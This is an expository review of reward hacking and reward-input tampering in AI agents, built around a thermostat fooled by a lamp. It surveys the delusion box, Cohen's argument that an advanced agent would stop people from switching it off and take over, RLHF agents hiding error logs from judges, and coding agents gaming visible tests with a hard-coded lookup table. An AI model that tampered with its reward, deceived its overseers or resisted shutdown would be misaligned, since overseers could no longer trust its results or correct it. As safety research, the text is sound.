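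Milder assumptions are not enough either. Everitt and colleagues assume that the designers can guarantee some states are free of corruption, and that at most two of the remaining "risky" states are corrupted. The agent can move anywhere and stay there, and high rewards are plentiful. Suppose there are ten risky states, with true rewards from 0.1 to 1. After exploring, the agent settles in the state that looks best. Its observations are also consistent with a world in which that state is worth 0.1 and the one that looks worst is worth 1. In that world, the agent gets 0.9 less reward than it could at every step from then on. This happens to an agent that maximises observed reward and, for almost any starting beliefs, to one that treats observed reward only as evidence about the true reward.

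If observed and true rewards never differed by more than $\varepsilon$, a policy that maximised the observed reward would lose at most $2\varepsilon$ per step. But Everitt and colleagues point out that all of their examples break this assumption, and so does the lamp. Its two scores differ by 10, which gives a limit of 20, more than the 6 that the worst choice in the table can lose. Their preferred solution is decoupled feedback, in which the agent can learn about the reward of one state while it is in another.

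Nik Khah (2026), in *Easy to Catch a Liar, Hard to Clear an Honest One*, turned the theorem into a game with two buttons, only one of which pays. After four rounds, the reports of what each button pays may reverse, either because the payouts have swapped or because the reporter has started lying. The reports are identical in both cases, however long the game runs. A verified record of what a single round really paid settles the question, because under the rules a reporter who starts lying never stops. Large language models received this record and had to answer with a single letter, without written reasoning. A 72-billion-parameter model caught the lying reporter every time, but it also called an honest reporter a liar 38% of the time when nothing had changed.

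The experiment shows that a particular learner may fail to answer a question even when it has enough information to do so in theory. The rule that makes one record sufficient is also a strong assumption, since a thermometer that agrees with a reference instrument at noon can still be wrong at 3 pm.

### Whether a safe proxy exists

Designers could also keep the agent unchanged and look for a proxy that is safe to maximise. Skalse and colleagues call a proxy unhackable if raising its expected return can never lower the expected true return. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) restates their two main theorems and corrects the second.

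The first theorem concerns sets of policies that contain an open set, which roughly means that they include every small variation on some policy. On such a set, an unhackable proxy must rank the policies exactly as the true reward does, unless it values them all equally. Suppose the heating controller uses the radiator with probability $p$ and the lamp with probability $q$. The expected score is $5p + 9q$ based on the reading and $5p - q$ based on the room. Moving a tenth of the probability from the radiator to the lamp raises the score based on the reading by 0.4 and lowers the score based on the room by 0.6. Without the lamp, $q$ is zero and the two scores are the same.

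The corrected second theorem shows that any finite set of policies has a useful, unhackable proxy that ranks the policies differently from the true reward, as long as the policies' state visit counts do not all lie on one line. This leaves some hope for designers who can restrict a controller to a short list of policies. Neural networks usually allow policies to vary continuously, so the first theorem is closer to how training works.

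*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* then applies the same analysis to errors in a model of the world. It obtains a similar impossibility result but finds no counterpart to the guarantee for finite sets. This matters for rewards based on a simulator's true state. They avoid sensor errors, but a policy can still do well in simulation by exploiting the simulator's mistakes.

### Reward-input tampering

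Neither of these models distinguishes an agent that finds an error from one that causes it. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2021) makes this distinction using causal influence diagrams. In these diagrams, squares stand for the agent's decisions, diamonds for its rewards and circles for everything else, and solid arrows show what can affect what. Influencing a quantity can be a means of getting reward only if the quantity lies on a path of arrows from a decision to a reward. A diagram can therefore rule out an incentive to influence a quantity but cannot prove that one exists, because an arrow means only that one thing may affect another.

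To describe tampering, they split the world into the features that matter for the task, $S_t$, and a variable $\Theta^O_t$ that describes how those features appear in the observation:

$$O_t = O(S_t;\, \Theta^O_t).$$

The agent's action $A_1$ can then raise the next reward along two paths:

$$A_1 \to S_2 \to O_2 \to R_2 \qquad \text{and} \qquad A_1 \to \Theta^O_2 \to O_2 \to R_2 .$$

The agent changes the world on the first path and changes how the world appears on the second. Reward-input tampering happens when the agent moves $\Theta^O$ outside its intended range. A range is allowed because some variation is harmless. For example, a robot that turns its head changes what its camera shows without tampering with its reward input.

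For the thermostat, $S$ is the room's temperature and $\Theta^O$ is the difference between the reading and that temperature. If the designers accept differences of up to half a degree, a controller that uses the lamp to create a difference of 5 degrees is tampering. When a guest switches on a lamp, the difference is also outside the range, but the agent has not tampered. Choosing the sunny hour is not tampering either, but it would count as gaming in the paper's terms. The paper treats reward-input tampering as one variety of gaming and distinguishes it from reward-function tampering, in which the agent changes the program that computes the reward.

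The main example is a grid in which the agent can push rocks and diamonds by walking into them. The intended task is to bring diamonds to a goal area. The agent sees only four squares, above and to the right of it, and earns reward for the diamonds that appear in its latest view of the goal area. Two special squares let it tamper with its view. Each visit to one adds a fake diamond, and each visit to the other adds a fake rock. The fakes move with the agent, like small pictures taped to a camera lens. A fifth fake removes them all.

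The grid contains one real diamond, and the agent can move it into the goal area with one step up and one to the right. But the agent earns the most reward by visiting the diamond square until all four visible squares show a fake diamond, then going to look at the goal area. It doesn't need to move the real diamond to do this. The same definition covers hiding things as well as faking them. *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) includes a small example of each, in which a report is falsified and an observation is hidden.

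To apply the definition, someone must specify which features are task-relevant and how far their appearance may vary. Everitt and colleagues note that holding a picture in front of a camera changes the relation between the image and the diamonds, but not the camera's relation to the full state of the world, since the camera still accurately shows whatever is in front of it. As with Africa and Ting's condition, the test's result depends on what the designers include in $S$.

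The diagrams also show how the source of the reward affects tampering. If the reward comes straight from the true state of a simulator, there is no $\Theta^O$ between them, so the agent cannot tamper with the input. If the agent and the reward share the same observation, tampering also blinds the agent, as when the grid agent can no longer see real diamonds behind the fake ones. If the reward uses a separate instrument, an agent that can reach it can tamper without losing information, for example by putting a lamp beside the second thermometer. Separate instruments are therefore safer only if they are also out of the agent's reach. One of the paper's proposals is to compute the reward from a belief about the state instead of the latest observation.

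*MONA* (2025) uses the same criterion to analyse agents that consider only the reward for the current step, which includes an overseer's approval. An ordinary agent may have an incentive to control all later states and rewards, but this kind of agent has an incentive to control only those of the current step. It would have no reason to spend the morning moving a lamp towards the sensor to gain reward in the afternoon. If the lamp is already by the sensor and using it raises the reward immediately, the agent still has an incentive to use it.

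### The delusion box

The idea of an agent that controls its own inputs is older than these diagrams. In 2011, Ring and Orseau, in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, imagined a "delusion box" between the agent and the rest of the world. The box is a function $d$ that turns the observation coming from the world into the one the agent receives, and the agent can reprogram it at every step. At first it passes everything through unchanged. Ring and Orseau asked which of four idealised agents would use the box to deceive themselves:

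- A reinforcement-learning agent receives its reward as part of its observation. It programs the box to show the maximum reward.
- A goal-seeking agent has a goal instead of a reward, but the goal is defined by its observations. It programs the box to show that it has reached the goal, once this is quicker than reaching it.
- A prediction-seeking agent tries to predict its next observation. It makes the box produce something easy to predict.
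- A knowledge-seeking agent tries to rule out as many theories about the world as it can. It avoids constant use of the box, because the box's output can teach it nothing new about what lies behind it.

The goal-seeking agent matters most for engineers. Replacing a reward with an explicit goal changes nothing if the goal is still about readings.

The reinforcement-learning agent need not be certain that the box exists. Suppose it gives this a probability of $p$, rewards lie between 0 and 1, and it expects an average of $\bar r$ without the box. Using the box is worth at least $p$. Not using it is worth at most $p\bar r + (1-p)$, if the agent optimistically expects the maximum reward in worlds that have no box. So it will use the box at the latest when

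$$p > \frac{1}{2-\bar r}.$$

An agent that does badly, with $\bar r = 0.2$, switches when $p$ exceeds about 0.56, while one with $\bar r = 0.9$ switches only above about 0.91. The more reward an agent gets from honest work, the more certain it must be before it switches. If the lamp fools the sensor with probability $p$, it earns $10p - 1$ points on average, so it beats the radiator's 5 points above a threshold of $p = 0.6$.

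Ring and Orseau call their results "statements" with "arguments" rather than theorems with proofs, and their agents are too powerful for any computer to run. Later work proves similar results in more ordinary settings. Africa and Ting consider a partially observable process with rewards between 0 and 1. They assume that one manipulating action is available in every state and always produces an observed reward of 1, while honest actions earn at most $r_{task} < 1$ on average. Then manipulation is better than any honest action by at least $1 - r_{task}$, however much the agent cares about the future. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) proves that rewiring the reward is the best action, whatever the agent believes about the state of the world, if it guarantees more than any genuine reward could.

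The conclusion depends heavily on the assumptions that the manipulation is available, reliable and more rewarding than any honest behaviour. Designers can try to make each of these false. A surcharge on the lamp, for example, targets the last by making the manipulation less rewarding.

The proofs also describe optimal policies, which training may not find. The theory is too pessimistic if an agent never discovers the lamp, but it can also be too optimistic. *Satisfied, Not Solving* capped what an agent could gain from its satisfaction signal, so that solving the task was the optimal policy in every setting it checked. In both tasks, PPO, a widely used training algorithm, still produced agents that relieved their simulated needs without solving the task.

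## Whether training can make a controller pursue the quantity and not the reading

Designers might hope that training will sort out the difference between the room and the reading by itself. The two match almost all the time, and it is normally the room's temperature that moves the reading. The main argument against this hope has four premises:

1. Training changes a controller only in response to the implemented reward, which a computer calculates from the reading.
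2. The reading matches the room's temperature throughout training.
3. While the two match, a controller that keeps the reading at 20 degrees and one that keeps the room at 20 degrees earn the same reward.
4. If the two ever differ during training, the controller that follows the reading earns more.

When the reading matches conditions in the room, training therefore doesn't favour a controller that pursues those conditions over one that pursues the reading. When they differ, a reward computed from the reading favours the controller that pursues the reading, which is not the one the designers want. More training doesn't help, because the reward is still computed from the reading.

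The same is true of a learner that forms explicit beliefs about its reward. Let $H_q$ be the hypothesis that the reward depends on the quantity, $H_r$ that it depends on the reading, and $D$ the rewards so far. By Bayes' rule,

$$\frac{P(H_q \mid D)}{P(H_r \mid D)} = \frac{P(D \mid H_q)}{P(D \mid H_r)} \cdot \frac{P(H_q)}{P(H_r)}.$$

Suppose the learner starts out favouring $H_q$ over $H_r$ by 1,000 to 1. After a year of days when the reading matches the room, the odds are unchanged, because both hypotheses predicted every reward equally well. Then one evening the lamp is on, and the learner gets the full reward even though it can tell from other evidence that the room is cold. If such a fault happens only once in 100,000 evenings under $H_q$, while $H_r$ predicts the reward with certainty, the odds become 100 to 1 in favour of $H_r$.

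None of this shows that training will produce a controller that follows the reading. The rewards don't determine whether it follows the reading or the temperature, so that depends on other things, such as the network's structure or what it learned earlier. The argument fails if the reward comes from the true temperature in a simulator whose sensor is sometimes wrong.

In a real building, designers could define the reward by the room's temperature without measuring it, and leave the agent to infer how well it is doing. *Reinforcement learning with imperceptible rewards* finds that such problems are in general unlearnable, even under assumptions that rule out traps. As with ambiguous sensors in the four-variable model, the agent cannot tell apart two buildings that always produce the same readings, however much experience it has.

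### The box and the camera

Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022) give the fullest version of the argument in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*. They analyse an idealised agent that learns about its goal from its observations, and conclude that it can never separate a message from what the message refers to. When people send a large reward because something in the world pleases them, the agent may decide that sending the reward was what pleased them, and no observation can refute that belief.

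Cohen makes the argument harder for himself by granting the designers a perfect measurement. In a podcast interview, Hear This Idea's *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*, he imagines a magic box that displays a number between 0 and 1, which is always a correct report of how good the world is. A camera points at the box, a program turns the image into a number, and the agent receives that number as its reward. Nobody can give the agent a ready-made model of the world, so it has to work out for itself what the reward depends on. It could arrive at either of two models:

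- In the *distal* model, the reward equals the number on the box.
- In the *proximal* model, the reward equals the number that the camera sees.

Both models fit every past reward as long as nothing has come between the box and the camera. The agent can test them by holding a sheet of paper with a different number in front of the camera. If the box shows 0.4 and the paper 0.9, the agent receives 0.9, which refutes the distal model. Any other test would end the same way, because the box affects the reward only through the camera.

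The argument needs six assumptions, most of which Cohen thinks could fail for some agents.

| Assumption about a very advanced agent | Where it could fail |
|---|---|
| It thinks of explanations for its reward at least as well as people do | Narrow tasks that a fixed set of habits can handle |
| It plans rationally under uncertainty and recognises the value of information | An agent built to be pessimistic about anything new, which Cohen has designed |
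| It doesn't start with a strong bias against the proximal model | An agent that has only ever dealt with a chessboard |
| Experiments to separate the models are cheap | An agent that counts only its next few rewards |
| With enough possible actions, it can probably gain lasting control of its reward | An agent physically sealed in with its operator |
| It can beat a less capable opponent in any contest that it is possible to win | Cohen regards this one as clear |

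If the first four assumptions hold, the agent pursues what the camera sees. The other two concern what it can do in that pursuit. People would switch off an agent they caught holding paper in front of the camera, so Cohen expects an agent that plans far ahead to hold back until it can stop them from doing so, which in his view means taking over the world.

The lamp and the radiator show how the assumptions about planning, bias and cost depend on one another. The radiator scores 5 points a day on either model. The lamp scores 9 if the reward depends on the reading and −1 if it depends on the room. An agent that gives the reading a probability of $p$ can try the lamp for a day, keep using it if it scores 9, and otherwise go back to the radiator. Over $H$ days, the trial changes its expected total by $4pH - 6(1-p)$, so the trial is worthwhile if

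$$p > \frac{3}{2H+3}.$$

An agent that cares about a single day needs to be 60% sure that the reading is what matters before it tries the lamp. With a horizon of 100 days, 1.5% is enough. But if the agent initially gives this a one-in-a-million chance, it needs a horizon of about 1.5 million days. A strong enough initial bias against the reading therefore keeps even an agent that plans decades ahead from trying the lamp.

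One of the interviewers at Hear This Idea suggested that designers could create such a bias by showing the agent the sheet of paper during training and telling it that those rewards don't count. Cohen answered that the designers would need some way to tell it, such as a button. The proximal model then becomes "the reward is what the camera sees unless someone presses the button", which fits all the data again. This model is a little more complicated than before, and Cohen allows that enough such complications might lead an agent to ignore the proximal model altogether. He would like to see someone investigate this.

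### Reward as a training signal and reward as a goal

Cohen's agent tries to find out where its reward comes from, but Alex Turner objects in a 2022 essay, *Reward is not the optimization target*, that trained agents may not do this. He defines a "reward optimizer" as an agent that gets a lot of reward and reliably chooses reward without completing the task over completing it without reward. He argues that training on reward need not produce such an agent.

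A later note limits the essay to model-free policy-gradient methods, which adjust a policy directly and do not learn a separate model of the environment. In its simplest form, such a method changes the network's weights $\theta$ after each action $a$ in state $s$ by

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \alpha\,(G - b)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s),$$

where $\pi_\theta(a \mid s)$ is the probability that the policy gives to the action, $G$ is the return that followed, $b$ is a typical return, and $\alpha$ sets the size of the step. The reward only determines how much more or less likely the action becomes. Nothing in the formula requires the network to represent reward, let alone aim for it. If a heating controller never switches on the lamp during training, no update ever makes the lamp more attractive, however many points it would have earned.

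This protects the room only as long as the controller never tries the lamp. Suppose the controller usually runs the radiator, so that $b$ is about 5, and one day it switches on the lamp at random and gets a reward of 9. The difference is +4, so the update makes it more likely to choose the lamp again. Enough of these updates produce a controller that leaves the room cold, whether or not anything in the network represents reward. That controller may still not be a reward optimizer in Turner's sense, because it might have learned only a habit of using that particular lamp. Finding out would require giving it a kettle that would warm the sensor just as well and seeing whether it ignores it.

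The hosts of Hear This Idea put a version of the objection to Cohen. They suggested that breeding from the best of ten dogs in each generation could produce dogs that do a task well, though no dog learns that anyone is selecting them. Cohen replied with the example of an agent that plays a series of unfamiliar video games, 50 times each. To do well, it has to use the first few plays of each game to find out what counts as success. It must therefore treat some observation, such as the score on the screen, as evidence about its goal, and it can interfere with that observation. He added that if an agent got far more reward than any person could, it would take a great deal of evidence to show that it wasn't trying to get reward.

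Part of the disagreement is about wording. Where others would say that an agent wants to win at chess, Cohen says it believes reward comes from winning. He prefers his wording because it makes clear how strong a bias the agent must have to settle on winning as the source of reward and never consider the computer that keeps the score.

The interviewers also pointed out that evolution selected people for leaving descendants, yet few people make that their aim. Cohen answered that evolution is slow and works only on what has happened. It has not had time to adapt people to sperm banks, for example. A training algorithm with a model of the world could test policies in such imagined situations before they arose.

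His reply is convincing for agents that have to discover their task as they go. It applies less well to a heating controller with one fixed task, whose weights stop changing at installation. Language models are a harder case for Turner's side than the agents his formula suggests, because their training text discusses reward before reinforcement learning begins. Reinforcement learning then only has to strengthen an idea of pursuing reward that the model already has.

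### Which model a learner favours

If the rewards don't determine whether the controller learns to pursue the room or the reading, the learner's inductive bias does, meaning its tendency to favour some explanations over others that fit the data equally well. Learners often favour simple explanations, and the objection to Cohen is that the intended explanation, that rewards depend on the room, may be the simpler one.

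Cohen accepts this for chess. "I am rewarded for winning" is much simpler than a description of a planet with a computer on it that simulates chess games and records the winner. An agent whose only actions are moves on a board would also have trouble designing an experiment to tell the two explanations apart. But he told Hear This Idea that the simpler explanation's advantage shrinks for agents that do practical work. An agent that already has to understand cameras and computers needs to add very little to describe a reward that depends on what a camera records.

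For a thermostat, simplicity probably favours pursuing the reading. The reading is one of the network's inputs, while the network would have to work out the room's temperature from the reading, the heater's recent output and perhaps the time of day. It could learn to do this if it helped to predict later readings, but the reward provides no reason to aim at the estimated temperature.

Biases can also lead to goals that are neither the quantity nor the reading. In an example from the interview, a game character earns reward for reaching a star always placed at the right edge of the screen, and may learn to go right. Cohen thinks a capable agent that later found the star on the left would try one option, see what it earned and adjust. This works only if the agent still receives rewards, and he suspects it doesn't in some experiments on this failure.

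The other way to protect the room is to make interference not worthwhile for the agent. A short horizon does this because an experiment then takes up more of the time that matters to the agent. Cohen doubts that an agent could take over the world in an hour, but warns that an agent that counts only the next hour's rewards might find a way to stop the clock that ends the hour. Designers should therefore ask how long it would take the agent to stop the clock.

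### When people judge from partial observations

Designers can use people's judgements instead of a formula. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of examples of the agent's behaviour, and an algorithm infers a reward from their choices. If the people see everything that matters and their choices follow a standard model of noisy preference, enough comparisons determine the intended return up to a constant, which doesn't affect which policy is best.

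Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, ask what happens when people see only part of what happened. In their model the agent sees the full sequence of states $\vec s$, but the judge sees only a sequence of observations $\vec o$, and forms a belief $B(\vec s \mid \vec o)$ about what lay behind it. The judge then prefers $\vec o$ to $\vec o'$ with probability

$$\sigma\big(\beta\,[(\mathbf{B}G)(\vec o) - (\mathbf{B}G)(\vec o')]\big).$$

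$G$ is the true return, $\mathbf{B}G$ is the return the judge expects after seeing the observations, $\beta$ measures how consistent the judge is, and $\sigma$ is a function that turns any number into a probability. If each state always produces the same observation, standard RLHF learns $\mathbf{B}G$ and treats it as the true return, so it rewards the agent for how good its work looks to the judge.

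Lang and colleagues prove that this can go wrong in two ways. A policy shows *deceptive inflation* if it makes the judge overestimate its performance more than a reference policy does, and looks better as a result. It shows *overjustification* if it makes the judge underestimate its performance less than the reference policy does, but actually performs worse. A policy that is best by the judge's standard but not truly best must show at least one of these faults relative to a truly best policy that is not best by the judge's standard.

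In both of their examples, an assistant installs software while a person reads the log. In the first, the assistant can hide the error messages from an installation that might fail. If the log doesn't mention the installation, the person has to guess whether the assistant skipped it or hid a failure. A person who rarely suspects hiding will teach the assistant to hide. In the second, a successful installation normally leaves no trace in the log, so a suspicious person will teach the assistant to produce long, detailed logs that nobody wants to read.

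Could the algorithm correct for what the judge cannot see? Lang and colleagues assume that it knows the judge's beliefs exactly, and prove that infinitely many comparisons then determine $G$ up to a constant and an element of

$$\ker \mathbf{B} \cap \operatorname{im} \Gamma .$$

The kernel, $\ker \mathbf{B}$, contains every change to the return that averages to zero under the judge's beliefs, whatever the judge observes. The image, $\operatorname{im}\Gamma$, contains the returns that are sums of rewards for individual states. If only zero belongs to both, the intended return can be inferred from the judge's choices. Otherwise, some changes to the return do not affect those choices.

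A landlord who judges a heating controller by its log faces the same problem. Let a warm room be worth $x$, a cold room with the lamp on $y$, and a cold room with the lamp off $z$. The log shows 20 degrees in the first two cases. The landlord thinks the lamp is off in nine such cases out of ten, and truly values the rooms at 10, 0 and 0. Comparisons between "20" and "15" in the log then reveal only that

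$$0.9x + 0.1y - z = 9.$$

The true values satisfy this equation, but so do $x = 0$, $y = 90$ and $z = 0$, which make the cold room with the lamp on the best of the three. More comparisons won't help, since they all produce this equation. If the designers can add that a cold room is worth the same whether the lamp is on or off, then $y = z$ and the equation gives $x - y = 10$, which is correct. In the example with the long logs, the requirement that returns be sums of rewards for individual states removes the ambiguity in a similar way. It doesn't in the example with the hidden errors, because a successful installation looks the same in the log whether or not the assistant was suppressing messages.

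In four simulated settings, standard RLHF never learned the truly best policy. A version that knew the simulated judge's beliefs learned it in three, though Lang and colleagues attribute one of these successes to luck because the feedback left some ambiguity. They also prove that when there is no ambiguity, small errors in the assumed beliefs cause only small errors in the inferred return. The harder practical problem is finding out what the judge believes. People do not hold beliefs about every detail of a complex environment, so Lang and colleagues suggest modelling only people's expectations about the features that matter to them.

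### The guarded vault

An agent often has information that its judges lack, so another approach is to ask the agent what it knows. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report from the Alignment Research Center, explores this idea with an imaginary vault that protects a diamond. The vault has so many sensors and actuators that no person can operate it. A trained predictor uses the camera's images to forecast what the camera will show if the vault carries out a given plan. The system searches for plans whose predicted video looks good to people.

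A plan can look equally good whether the diamond stays where it is or a thief replaces it with a fake or tampers with the camera. More cameras would help, but Christiano and colleagues are reluctant to rely on them. They want a method that works even in the worst case, and they see needing ever more sensors to protect the diamond from one's own security system as a bad sign.

They reason that the predictor must in some sense know about the tampering, or it could not predict what the camera will show afterwards. So they imagine adding a "reporter", an extra part of the network that uses the predictor's internal calculations to answer questions such as whether the diamond is still there. People would train the reporter on simple cases, where a weak system runs the vault and they can follow everything that happens.

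Two different reporters would do equally well in this training. The *direct translator* works out the answer from the predictor's own model of the situation. The *human simulator* works out what a person would conclude from watching the video and reading the plan. In the simple cases people are right, so both reporters give the same answers. Once a plan is good enough to fool people, the human simulator will report that the diamond is safe. If people make any mistakes in the training answers, the human simulator will have lower training error because it reproduces them.

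This is the same problem as the thermostat's, with answers instead of actions. A training method that uses only the answers in the simple cases cannot distinguish the two reporters, so it cannot guarantee that it produces the honest one, even if every training answer is correct.

But a training method could look at more than that. Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results*, which describes entries to a contest for solutions, includes a strategy that considers pairs of situations that look identical on camera. In one the diamond is safe, and in the other someone has hacked the camera and stolen the diamond. The human simulator has to give the same answer in both, so designers could reward reporters whose answers depend on what is actually happening. The thermostat's reward, by contrast, never distinguishes two rooms with the same reading. Still, a reporter whose answers depended on the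 wrong thing, such as the thief's route, would also give different answers to situations that look the same on camera.

### Whether every controller controls only its perceptions

Perhaps it is a mistake to look for a controller that pursues the quantity. William Powers, the founder of perceptual control theory, argued in his 1973 book *Behavior: The Control of Perception* that living things act to keep their perceptions close to internal reference values. For example, a driver in a crosswind turns the wheel whichever way keeps the view of the road as it should be. If every controller works like this, each controls only its own perceptions, and it makes no sense to ask one to control the room itself.

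Powers is right about the thermostat beside the lamp. The thermostat holds its reading at 20 and lets the room settle at 18. But suppose an agent that correctly predicts the results of its plans faces the earlier choice, where using the radiator loses 5 points and warms the room, and using the lamp loses 1 point and warms only the sensor. If the agent ranks plans by the predicted reading, the two are equally good, so it chooses the lamp because it loses fewer points. If it ranks them by the predicted temperature of the room and cares enough about warmth to give up the extra 4 points, it chooses the radiator. The sensors and the predictions are the same in both cases, so what an agent senses doesn't determine what it ranks outcomes by.

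A defender of Powers could answer that the predicted room temperature is itself a signal inside the agent, and so a perception. His theory allows for perceptions that the mind builds from simpler ones. In this broad sense, the claim that behavior controls perception is hard to deny, but it no longer implies that warming only the sensor would satisfy the agent.

The agent need not even treat its own future estimates as its target. Suppose a third plan would damage its memory so that tomorrow it believes a 15-degree room is at 20 degrees. If the agent ranks plans by the room temperature it now predicts, it rejects this one because it predicts a cold room. It would accept the plan only if it ranked outcomes by what it will later believe.

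The objection is partly correct. Ranking outcomes by the right quantity adds no information about that quantity, so the limits from the four-variable model still apply.

Agents that predict the results of their plans are probably not rare among capable systems. *General agents need world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that any agent able to generalise to goals that take several steps must have learned a predictive model of its environment. The paper also shows how to extract the model from the agent's policy, and that better performance or more complex goals require a more accurate model. The theorem doesn't establish which predicted quantity the agent uses to rank outcomes. For the reasons at the start of this section, a reward computed from the reading won't make the agent rank them by the state of the room, so designers may have to find the part of the agent's model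 that represents the room and define the objective in terms of it.

### Quantities with no counterpart in the agent's model

For that to work, the model must contain something that corresponds to what the designers mean. John Wentworth's essay *The Pointers Problem* argues that it may not. People mostly care about latent variables in their model of the world, which are things they infer, such as trees, cars and other people's happiness, rather than the light that reaches their eyes. They also care about the true values of these variables rather than their own estimates. For example, they want others to be happy, not just to look happy. But a latent variable is defined only within a model, and another model may have nothing that matches it.

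Wentworth's extreme example is a person who values the happiness of ghosts. This person wants the ghosts to be happy, and would not be content with a false belief that they are. If there are no ghosts, an AI that wants to help could either adopt the person's model, which makes bad predictions, or use a better model, in which the goal has no meaning.

Most goals are not like this. Wentworth thinks "tree" refers to a pattern that even an alien would notice, because examining one tree helps to predict what others are like. A variable can also have a counterpart in the other model without appearing there as a single item. Christiano and colleagues imagine a person who thinks of the diamond as in the vault, in a thief's bag or out of the country, and a predictor that records only what is at each point in space. To translate between the two models, a program would search the points for the diamond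 and check which description fits its position.

Having people choose between actions instead of outcomes does not avoid the problem either. *The Pointers Problem* notes that people would then have to predict what each action leads to, and that some actions may not fit into their model of the world at all, as genetic engineering would not have fitted into a premodern thinker's.

For a heating controller, the difficulty depends on which quantity the designers choose. Air temperature at a particular chair is easy to define without reference to anyone's model, and the designers can use a second thermometer to check whether a variable inside the controller follows it. Comfort depends on humidity, draughts, clothing and mood, and two occupants may mean different things by it. A network trained on temperatures and valve positions is unlikely to develop a variable for comfort, and if it did, the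 designers would need the occupants' help to recognise it.

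## Experiments in which the measured score rose and the intended result did not

A reward computed from a reading gives a controller no incentive to control the quantity it measures. How often this causes failures has to be determined empirically, but researchers have recorded many systems whose scores rose without the intended result improving. Most of the older cases involve simulated physical control, and most of the recent ones involve language models that write software.

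### An aircraft, a hand and a brick

One of the oldest cases is a 1998 experiment on landing an aircraft in a simulator, described in *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025). It used an evolutionary algorithm, which repeatedly keeps and varies the candidates that score best. The algorithm earned a perfect score by producing a force too large for the simulator to store, so the stored number overflowed to zero. The controlled variable was the force on the aircraft, and the reading was the stored number, which was wrong in just the states that the search found.

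In a well-known robotic case, a simulated hand was supposed to grasp a ball. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026), a survey for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describes how the hand fooled a human observer by hovering in front of the ball. The controlled variable was whether the hand held the ball, but the reading was a flat camera image.

*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) describes the training method, a form of RLHF in which people compare video clips one or two seconds long. Even if the reward network received the exact positions of the hand and the ball, it would learn to reward hovering, because it is trained to predict the choices of people looking at the picture.

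The method assumes that people answer at random a tenth of the time, which covers slips of attention but not a mistake that every judge makes whenever the hand lines up with the ball. Christiano, Leike and colleagues also found that collecting new comparisons throughout training keeps the agent from exploiting weaknesses in the learned reward. That helps if the network has learned the wrong preferences, but people looking through the same camera would make the same mistake again. A second camera at the side would have shown the space between hand and ball, so this is a sensing gap, created by the position the hand moved to.

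A brick-stacking robot received a misplaced reward for a different reason. In *Data-efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dexterous Manipulation*, Popov, Heess and colleagues (2017) trained a simulated arm to pick up a Lego brick and stack it on another. The simulator supplied the bricks' positions, so the reward did not depend on a sensor that could be fooled. The arm learned nothing when it was rewarded only for stacked bricks, because random movements almost never stack a brick. Popov and colleagues therefore added smaller rewards for steps along the way, including 0.25 for grasping the brick, compared with 1 for a finished stack. They counted the brick as grasped once it was at least 3 cm above the table, reasoning that it could be there only if the arm was holding it. In requirements engineering, this link between the brick's height and the arm's grasp is called an accuracy assumption.

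In one version of a simulated brick-stacking experiment, the arm earned the grasping reward by flipping the brick, because the designers had measured height from the wrong point on it. In the usual retelling, that point was on the underside, which faces up once the brick is upside down. The simulator measured the point's height correctly, but that height was a badly chosen variable, so a better sensor would not have helped. In other versions, the arm grasped the brick in a way that made stacking impossible, or held on to it because letting go would end the grasping reward before the stacking reward began.

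Popov and colleagues eventually found a way to reward only the finished stack. They started episodes at points along a successful run, so the arm often came close enough to the goal to reach it by chance. This removed the need for the intermediate rewards and their assumptions. The trained policies stacked the bricks from 95.5% of 1,000 random starting positions. But the reward still depended on knowing where the bricks were, which would take extra instruments on a real robot.

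The experiments with the hand and the brick show that such failures happen, but they don't measure how often. The best evidence of their frequency now comes from programming.

### Tests as a reading of working software

Programmers check software with automated tests, which run it on chosen inputs and compare its outputs with the expected ones. When a language model writes the software, the test results are the reading, and the controlled variable is whether the software meets its specification. The accuracy assumption is that software meets its specification if it passes the tests.

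This assumption can fail in two ways. An agent can change the tests or the scoring program, much as the thermostat with the lamp changes its own reading. It can also leave both alone and write software that passes these tests but fails elsewhere, as when the thermostat picks the sunny hour.

Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026), in *SpecBench*, measured how far test results can overstate the quality of software. They gave coding agents 30 large tasks, from a program that reads a common data format to an operating system kernel. The agents saw the specification and a set of tests, each covering one feature. A second set of tests, which the agents never saw, used the same features in combination. The measure is the difference between the two pass rates:

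$$\Delta = s_{\text{visible}} - s_{\text{hidden}}.$$

The specification already requires the features to work together, so software that meets it should pass both sets.

Nearly all the agents did almost perfectly on the visible tests, but their scores on the hidden tests varied widely. In one SQL database, the code for selecting, joining and grouping data passed every visible test, but these parts shared too little information to handle a query that used all of them, and the database passed 35% of the hidden tests. The worst gaps between visible and hidden scores grew with the size of the task. For every tenfold increase in the length of the reference program, the 90th percentile of the gap rose by about 27 percentage points, although length explained only about a fifth of the variation.

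The most extreme case involved a compiler, a program that translates source code into machine instructions. The agent used an existing compiler to work out the right outputs for the visible test programs, then stored them in a 2,900-line table. Its own program looked up outputs in that table instead of compiling the source code. It passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones.

An earlier attempt in the same run had produced a real compiler, which passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. The search procedure around the agent kept whichever version scored higher on the visible tests, so it replaced this partly working compiler with the useless table. The model's weights did not change during the run, so selecting by visible test score was enough to cause this.

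Such deliberate exploits were rare. Most gaps came from features that did not work together or from neglected edge cases, and weaker models had larger gaps. Incompetence explains these findings at least as well as cheating does, and *Countdown-Code* (2026) warns that passing visible tests while failing hidden ones is not in itself evidence of reward hacking. Its monitor counts a solution as reward hacking only if it copies values from the visible tests or returns fixed answers designed to pass them. That standard is right for judging an agent's conduct, but a developer deciding whether to rely on the tests must consider the gap whatever its cause.

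Adding tests does not always narrow the gap. When Zhao and colleagues added visible tests that combined features, the average gap fell from 35 points to 9 for the database task but rose by 25 points for the compiler task. The added tests seem to have helped where the agent could build the intended program but had no reason to do so without them.

### When an agent can reach the scoring program

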